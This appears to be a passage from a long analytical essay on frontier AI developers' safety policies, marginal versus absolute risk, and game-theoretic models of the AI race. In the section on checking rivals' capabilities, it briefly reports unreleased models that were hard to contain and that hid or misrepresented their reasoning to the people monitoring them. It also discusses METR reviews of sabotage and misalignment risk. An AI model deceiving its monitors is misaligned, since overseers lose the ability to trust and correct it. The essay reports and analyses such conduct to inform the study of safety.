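However, the company can still change a frozen baseline. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that a steady or slowing overall rate of progress wouldn't meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It made that change because it wanted to detect runaway acceleration. But people outside the company need to be able to tell whether a revision like this corrects the threshold or just suits the company.

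A fixed benchmark can show how far a series of small increases has gone. Mowshowitz describes one from Anthropic's August report, a test of how many past technical problems at the company a model can diagnose. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could replace its research staff entirely. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, the stronger model that Anthropic kept for internal use, scored 62.8%. Model 2 is therefore 12.5 percentage points above Mythos 5 and 22.2 points below the 85% mark.

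A ceiling or a budget requires an estimate of the total risk, and current estimates are very rough. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report treats about 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate for a catastrophe from novel biological weapons, and cites other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. A regulator with a 3% ceiling would have little room for further increases under the first figure and far more under the second.

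Someone also needs authority over every developer, because no company can make its rivals stay under a limit on risk. Anthropic says its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a case for safety and whether each case was good enough.

### Anthropic's promise to report the whole risk

Without a ceiling on total risk, companies can at least tell people how high it has become. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge significant absolute risk, even when its own marginal share is small, is meant to do this. Under its 2024 clause, Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems only if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival. The current promise has no such condition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, which also published Williams and colleagues' brief, describes the Risk Reports as a way for Anthropic to signal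 that it considers the industry's risk unacceptable. Such a signal doesn't stop any company from adding risk, but it could make a slow rise in the total easier to notice.

Both Risk Reports so far cover absolute as well as marginal risk, as Anthropic promised. But Anthropic hasn't yet rated any absolute risk above "low", so it hasn't had to keep the promise in the case that matters most, where the absolute risk is large but the company's marginal share is small.

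Anthropic's risk ratings have gone up. In February, it rated three of its four main risks "very low" and the fourth, novel chemical and biological weapons, "low" with substantial uncertainty. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it rated misalignment, automated research and biological weapons all "low".

It is less clear how much the risk itself rose. Anthropic thought its arguments about misalignment probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. For weapons, it also revised the February rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. Mowshowitz adds that about 50,000 people took part, and that the filters were off because the traffic was labeled as internal use. So at least part of the apparent rise since February was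 a correction. Anthropic couldn't have disclosed a risk it hadn't noticed, and its main worry was that there might be other gaps like this one.

Ratings in words can also hide an increase in risk. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than" for its earlier models, so by its own account the risk had risen within the same category. On June 25, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) corrected "low" to "very low" in a summary to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, the August report raised the rating to "low". If "low" covered everything up to 5% in the half-point example, the first eight releases would not change the rating.

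Even a rough number would show such a rise sooner, especially if Anthropic compared every report with the first one. Under its policy, each report should instead cover noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report, and the company should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't "significantly increase the level of risk". A company could meet that standard in every report and, after enough reports, still have far more risk than it started with.

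## Whether a careful developer makes its rivals safer or faster

Most of the calculations so far are based on the assumption that rivals don't react when one developer enters, leaves or relaxes a safeguard. In practice, rivals might copy a careful developer's precautions or rush to keep up with it. Either reaction changes the baseline, because without the developer, the rivals' models would have been more dangerous in the first case and less dangerous in the second.

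### One careful entrant

Suppose several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and the first to succeed determines what happens to everyone. Whichever of them gets there first, its system will fail catastrophically with probability 0.5. A more careful company then joins. Its system would fail with probability 0.3, and it has a one-in-three chance of being first. If the others carry on as before, the total risk falls to:

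**2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.433**

The table shows what happens if they don't carry on as before.

| Rivals' chance of failure after the entry | Total risk | Change from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.367 | −0.133 |
| 0.50 | 0.433 | −0.067 |
| 0.55 | 0.467 | −0.033 |
| 0.60 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.567 | +0.067 |

If the newcomer makes its rivals hurry and their chance of failure rises by more than 0.1, its arrival leaves the world worse off, assuming the newcomer stays as careful as it was. If competition raises every developer's chance of failure equally, including the newcomer's, a rise of 0.067 is enough to cancel the benefit.

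The limit of 0.1 comes from a general rule:

**largest harmless rise in rivals' risk = entrant's safety advantage × its chance of being first ÷ its rivals' chance of being first**

With a one-in-ten chance of being first, the limit would be only 0.022. A company that probably won't be first does little good by being careful with its own system, so making the others hurry even a little could outweigh that good.

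### A race in which every team cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers give up to win. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

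A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At zero enmity it doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others do.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. Lowering safety also adds a risk of disaster, which matters to the team only in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). More teams therefore mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from the risk it adds.

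Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it can't win otherwise. When every team's capability is public, even a strong team takes fewer precautions if the runner-up is close. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up would give up almost all its precautions to win, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability can stay ahead only by limiting its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

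However, extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking (a high μ). With μ at 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race. When μ and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

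In the table, a third team adds 33, 17 or 11 points of risk, depending on what the teams know. All three exceed the 10 points that the careful entrant could add to its rivals' risk without doing net harm. But the teams in the model differ only in capability. None cares more about safety than the others or learns from their methods, so the model includes the harm a newcomer does by intensifying the race but omits any good it does by example.

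### Newer models of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all, but arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. In the model, two companies spend 11% of their computing power on capability and face a 53% risk of catastrophe. Three companies spend 50% and face a 75% risk. With four or five companies, the risk is 81%.

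These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the value of arriving early so that three companies would spend 50%. The difference between two companies and three is more informative. Gan assumed that an extra company adds no danger if everyone works at the same pace, so the whole rise from 53% to 75% comes from hurrying. When he instead gave every company a fixed hazard of its own, extra companies sometimes led each one to slow down, but the total risk still rose in the cases he calculated.

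In this model, if one of the three companies almost stops capability research, the other two only partly follow. They cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three to the same restraint would lower the risk to 6%. With three companies, a small cut by one makes its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

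Better safety methods also make companies faster. If safety research became 25% more productive at all three companies, the risk at their old pace would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would respond by racing harder, which would bring the risk to 66%, a fall of 9 points instead of 12. So a careful developer that gives its safety techniques away could make its rivals both safer and faster.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of the safety research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up, but a firm that is behind still races until it reaches the leader's level. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist, because each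 firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A careful developer's example would probably matter most in this middle range, since it could change those expectations.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that knowing more about rivals is dangerous, but teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, and a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same. Real companies make these decisions repeatedly, which favours the newer result.

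### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people race in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

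The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Looking for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent made one, and more likely to switch to a safe choice after their opponent played safe. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead.

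If both patterns hold among AI companies, the first would make a careful leader's example useful, while the second would make its lead dangerous. Both need confirming, since the researchers found them only after their main predictions had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company can endanger everybody. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes real opponents more likely to race too.

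### How precautions have spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included safeguards for released models, nine had capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. GovAI says many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic, in its own review, credits its framework with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write theirs.

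The companies had other reasons to write frameworks, though. METR had proposed the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish them. Google DeepMind published its framework that month, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed in February 2025. Anthropic could reply that governments found it easier to ask for something one company was already doing. OpenAI's first framework is better evidence of Anthropic's influence, because it came out within four months of Anthropic's and well before Seoul, but OpenAI could have taken the idea from METR.

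Legislation can spread a practice to companies that would not have copied it voluntarily. California now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. GovAI agrees with Anthropic that company frameworks helped shape that law and the rules in New York and the European Union. This is good evidence that the idea spread, but much weaker evidence that risk fell, since two frameworks can have the same headings and very different standards.

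Amodei describes a less visible kind of influence, in which recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic and those companies become "much more interested" in the practices behind that choice. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it. However, he doesn't name the companies or the practices, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but worries that candidates mention a practice to show Anthropic that they fit in, which gives the other company a false idea of how much recruits care about it. If so, the practice could still spread, but partly because of a misunderstanding.

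Outside reporting offers some support for the idea that staff can make a company more careful. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, its head of safety systems and several other senior staff had recently left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without the pause. But staff can object to a company's conduct whether or not a competitor sets a better example.

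Altman's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access is the clearest case of influence, because he made it in reply to Amodei's essay, within hours of its publication. Less than three weeks later, on September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and give a board committee oversight of the results. Amodei's essay may have helped bring about the accord, but so may the attack on Hugging Face, which had alarmed people across the industry. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race in his model.

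### How exceptions have spread

Competitor clauses appeared in a similar sequence to safety frameworks. Anthropic widened its own clause in October 2024, and five other companies introduced comparable provisions over the next six months. If Anthropic gets credit for the spread of safety frameworks because its policy came first, it may also have helped spread these exceptions.

The differences in wording make direct copying less likely. OpenAI attached conditions that Anthropic's clause lacked, and Meta built the comparison into its thresholds. Competition among these companies could have led each to the same idea separately. Google DeepMind narrowed its clause after seven months, so a company that loosens its rules doesn't always keep loosening them.

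It is hard to tell from release dates whether companies are rushing. They may release models close together because they are racing, or because they had access to similar chips and techniques. Bringing a release forward after a rival's announcement would be stronger evidence of haste. In August 2026, OpenAI did the opposite. Days after Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work. It was also slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

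### After Anthropic dropped its promise

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, some citing conditions about competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the index's reviewers share the institute's concerns.

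The finding shows that the retreat was widespread, but not that Anthropic led it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had adopted their competitor clauses at least ten months earlier. Anthropic may have been following them by then, or all three may have been responding to the same competition.

Google DeepMind updated its framework on April 17, less than two months after Anthropic's change. The update added a set of capability levels to track and strengthened a security standard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies mainly on its own judgement. The update is the opposite of what GovAI feared, but Google DeepMind may have been planning it before February.

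OpenAI's pause in August is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic's recent retreat made everyone laxer, because OpenAI could have used that retreat as an excuse to carry on. But OpenAI was reacting to its own unreleased models, which Altman said showed "various degrees of misalignment", so the pause is little evidence of how it would have treated a less alarming model. OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework at the time.

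The February change may have mattered more for Anthropic's ability to set an example. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and would weaken them only if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. For future safeguards beyond its basic commitments, Anthropic now starts with weaker ones and will go further only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. A company that waits for its rivals to adopt a safeguard doesn't show them that the safeguard is workable.

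### Running both races

Amodei maintains that a company can show that a precaution works without rushing to be first. Mowshowitz later objects that Anthropic is both demonstrating precautions and racing to be first, and he doesn't think this is a good tradeoff when a company can also lead by example from second place.

How worthwhile it is for Anthropic to stay at the frontier depends on how much influence it would lose by dropping back, which Amodei doesn't estimate. Commercial success probably makes a careful developer's example more persuasive. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI commercially, with two consecutive profitable quarters as it prepared to go public. This helps show other companies that they can afford to be careful, but it also gives them a reason to hurry.

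Mowshowitz's doubts about Anthropic's standard of care make the deal look worse still. If the careful entrant's chance of failure were 0.45 instead of 0.3, it could raise its rivals' risk by only 0.025 before doing more harm than good. That limit applies to its net effect on them, so if the rivals also copied enough of its methods to cut their risk by 0.05, haste could add up to 0.075 before the total rose.

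Determining whether Anthropic is within such a limit would require measuring both effects, but copied precautions are much easier to see than haste. A company that adopts a rival's safety policy usually publishes it, and a legislature that borrows from the policy leaves a public record. A company that shortens its testing because a rival is close, however, has a strong incentive not to disclose it. The public record is therefore likely to make a careful developer's influence look better than it is.

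## When every developer claims to be the safer one

The careful entrant in the race example lowered total risk because its system really was less likely to fail than its rivals' systems. A real company has to judge whether its own system is safer, and most of today's frontier developers have at some point given a reason why AI would be safer in their hands.

### What the founders said

OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman was making most of the broad argument six years before Anthropic existed. In *Introducing OpenAI*, the launch announcement that December, the founders wrote that the world would need a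 leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its self-interest.

The public can read the email because of a lawsuit. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, left its board in 2018, and sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of abandoning its non-profit mission. The emails and testimony from *Musk v. OpenAI* show that the founders feared a rival and soon feared one another. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind win would be really bad news.

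In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over who would control a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He reminded Musk that they all wanted to keep DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, from creating an "AGI dictatorship" (artificial general intelligence is roughly AI that can do most of what people can). He wrote that it was therefore a bad idea to adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. He also told Altman that he and Brockman hadn't been able to fully trust Altman's judgement during the negotiations.

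Private emails are better evidence of sincerity than a launch announcement, but they are still imperfect. Altman was writing in 2015 to Elon Musk, who already distrusted Google and whose support Altman wanted.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But OpenAI had to decide which projects qualified, and people who start a company because they distrust the existing ones are unlikely to judge their rivals generously. OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, just after its board fired Altman. Sutskever testified in the Musk case that the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. He was unhappy with the idea, the talks ended without a deal, and Altman was back within days.

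Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to several former employees, the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of them said personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a role.

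Two more companies came from OpenAI's founders. Musk started xAI in 2023, after telling Fox News that a "maximum truth-seeking AI" might be the best path to safety. He argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out something as interesting as humans. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, so that commercial pressure couldn't interfere with safety. Its founders also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

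Meta and Google DeepMind make their own versions of this claim. Mark Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that Meta's open models should be safer than closed ones because anyone can scrutinise them and no small group ends up with all the power. Concern about safety at Google DeepMind, which the others were worried about, predates any of its rivals. Shane Legg, a co-founder, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, and Hassabis told *Time* in 2023 that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things".

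### Whether they can all be right

Only one developer can be the safest, but several weaker claims can be true together. Four developers out of five can be safer than the fifth. Developers can also mean different things by safety. Publishing a model's weights prevents one company from controlling it but makes misuse much harder to stop, so Meta could be the best of the group at preventing concentrated control and the worst at preventing misuse. Altman's email was about who would control AI, while Anthropic's founders were worried about how carefully OpenAI was building it.

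The broad argument needs a stronger claim than any of these: that total risk from every danger is lower with the developer than without it. Several companies could sincerely believe this and all be wrong. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain why that is likely. They consider situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everybody. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

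Suppose five groups are each thinking of starting a frontier AI company. Each would raise total risk, but has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would lower that risk. The chance that all five get it right and stay out is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one enters is about 67%.

| Groups considering it | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 20% of the time |
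|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |

Nobody in this example is greedy or careless, and each group is right four times out of five. But the groups that go ahead are the ones that overestimated themselves. As more groups become able to build frontier AI, the chance that one of them will make this mistake grows, even if none gets worse at judging.

A group could partly correct for this by asking what the others concluded. Suppose new entrants would either all help or all do harm, both are equally likely beforehand, and each group judges correctly 80% of the time. A group that concludes it would help can be 80% confident, but if it learns that four others concluded the opposite, its confidence should fall to about 1.5%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a similar approach, a principle of conformity under which people in this position give weight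 to what the others think instead of acting on their own judgement alone.

AI founders would find this hard to do. Groups that decide not to start a company rarely announce it, so founders mostly see the people who went ahead. Founders can also reply that the groups aren't alike, and that the other four were right to stay out because they would have been careless. This is a fair reply in principle, but a group that overestimates how careful it is would make it too.

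The calculation also assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same essays and reasoned alike, the chance that anyone enters would fall from 67% to 20%, but if one entered, all five would. The history above fits neither case very well, since each new company gave the next founders another rival to worry about. The curse also can't show that any particular company was wrong to enter. If all five groups would have lowered the risk and each judged independently, at least one would almost certainly have noticed.

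### Checking a rival's capabilities

Williams and colleagues set out three steps for a developer that wants to justify its conduct by comparison. It must determine that the rival's model has reached a capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise total risk.

Even the first step is difficult for a company's own models. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its stronger biological protections without knowing whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. It knows far less about its rivals' models, and it can't test some of them at all.

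*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Outsiders learn about such models mainly from what the models do, as when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

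How much rivals' unreleased models matter to a comparison depends on the danger. A criminal can't use a model that a company keeps to itself, unless someone steals it, so a developer deciding whether to relax a filter against misuse should compare public models. For loss of control, the unreleased models matter most. Rivals will know even less about each other's models if companies start reserving their best ones for internal use, which Mills reports that some people at both companies are discussing. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

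### Checking its safeguards

Companies keep some safeguards secret, and others don't show up in a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues add that two companies can get equally good protection from quite different techniques, so a rival that lacks a particular filter may be just as safe. They also doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, which they would need to judge a rival's weaker.

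Published figures can be hard to interpret even when they are accurate. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistakenly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it. The article also reports that Anthropic announced that month that its new models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity.

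Suppose an old filter stopped 100 biology requests a day, of which 5 were dangerous, and a new one stops only 15, an 85% reduction. If the 15 include all 5 dangerous requests, the new filter is better. If they include only 1, it lets through 4 dangerous requests that the old one would have caught. A rival would need to know what the filter misses as well as how often it blocks requests, and the company has good reason not to publish a list of what gets through.

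In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's public models, and each relaxed some outer safeguards so that the other could run its tests. This is a sensible way to study a model's own behavior, but it leaves out the filters and monitoring that a competitor clause is mostly about.

A developer also has several rivals, and one careless rival is enough to trigger a clause like OpenAI's. Suppose five rivals all have safeguards as good as the developer's own, and the developer has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging each of them to be weaker. There is then a 67% chance that at least one rival will seem to justify relaxing the developer's safeguards.

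### Checking the effect on total risk

To know whether a filter still prevents harm, a developer would have to know how many of the people it stops succeed elsewhere, but their later attempts are in other companies' records. OpenAI's refusal didn't stop the campaign against Takaichi, and the company found out only because the user came back to ask for help with a report on it. Companies could learn more by sharing information about banned users, but an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer leaves no record for them to share.

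The developer also has to get all three steps right. If it has a 90% chance of being right at each one, independently, it has only a 73% chance of being right at all three. Its mistakes may also be biased. Williams and colleagues are especially concerned about a company overestimating what a rival's model can do and underestimating how well the rival protects it, and both errors favour relaxing safeguards.

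### Grades from outside

Outsiders have tried to compare the companies. The Future of Life Institute, whose Summer 2026 index found the widespread retreat from pledges to pause, has independent experts grade companies from A to F on evidence in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and plans for controlling superintelligence. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba got a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe from the most advanced systems.

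The index covers conduct as well as promises, but the panel works largely from public documents and companies' own survey answers, so a company that publishes a lot can get more credit than one that does careful work in secret. The overall grade also depends on how much each area counts. A company could gain marks for protecting whistleblowers, or lose them over a chatbot's everyday harms, without becoming any more or less likely to cause a catastrophe.

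*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies on their written frameworks only, using 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, most of whom worked at the non-profit SaferAI, gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so Anthropic was further from what the industry had already shown to be possible (20 points) than from the median company (16 points).

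Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. Anthropic scored much higher than the rest on having an executive responsible for risk, with 75% against a median of zero. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let companies weaken their standards together.

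They acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, that some of the scoring was subjective, and that a company might not do what its framework promises. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Neither ranking measures a company's effect on its rivals, which is the main difficulty with using either one in the broad argument. A developer could come top of both and still raise total risk by making everyone else hurry.

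Being the safest developer may also not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

### Evaluators on the inside

METR has seen more than the people who grade public documents. It reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic's staff found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR (2026) saw non-public material for its critical review of Anthropic's section on automated research in May 2026. It then published an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

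METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), covered the August report's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

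If the risk was low because Anthropic's models were limited, the rating is little evidence that its extra care was working, and so does little to support its claim to be the careful developer. A careless company with equally limited models would have had a low risk too. The reason for the low rating also gets weaker with each stronger model.

Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who compared Anthropic with its rivals using only published documents would probably have overrated Anthropic. They might have overrated the rivals too, but they couldn't have known that from the documents.

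More of this access is becoming permanent. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

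METR now has people at both companies, so it may be better placed than anyone else to say which has the stronger safeguards. It has already worked with rival developers once, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents working inside a company could start operating outside its control. A fair ranking would need similar access and similar freedom to publish at each company, which the current agreements don't provide. Embedded evaluators could help a lot with the first two checks, but one company's effect on total risk depends on what happens outside both companies.

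### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and they accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

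The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and David Krueger, whose objection to marginal risk appeared earlier. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. People who disagree that much about AI can't all have the same idea of what a safe company would do, but they could still agree that Anthropic doesn't live up to its description of itself.

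CAIS made three charges against Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The second is that in February it "quietly" dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic did drop them, but "quietly" is a strange way to describe a change that it announced and defended in public. The third is that Anthropic has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Mowshowitz's discussion of a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted partly supports this. He found the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

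Anthropic answers its critics with the idea of a race to the top. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to prove that careful development and commercial success can go together, and to get its competitors to compete with it on safety. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, it had said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry".

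Both replies compare Anthropic with other companies, which the statement mostly doesn't. Its introduction says Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing to build superintelligence, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company while it does so. Someone could sign it and still think Anthropic has the best safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's position is close to this. Its panel had put Anthropic at the top of the index, yet the institute's chair, president and chief government affairs officer all signed the statement, and its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) came out the same day.

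Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, as it claims to be. Suppose Anthropic has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first and a 30% chance of failing catastrophically if it does, while two rivals each have a 20% chance of being first and a 50% chance of failing. Anthropic then accounts for 18 percentage points of risk and each rival for 10, because Anthropic is much more likely to be first, and the total is 38%. If Anthropic had never existed and its rivals were no more careful as a result, the total would be 50%. But if its presence had raised every developer's chance of failure, including its own, by more than 12 points, the world would be better off without it.

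## How other industries and courts treat comparison with what already exists

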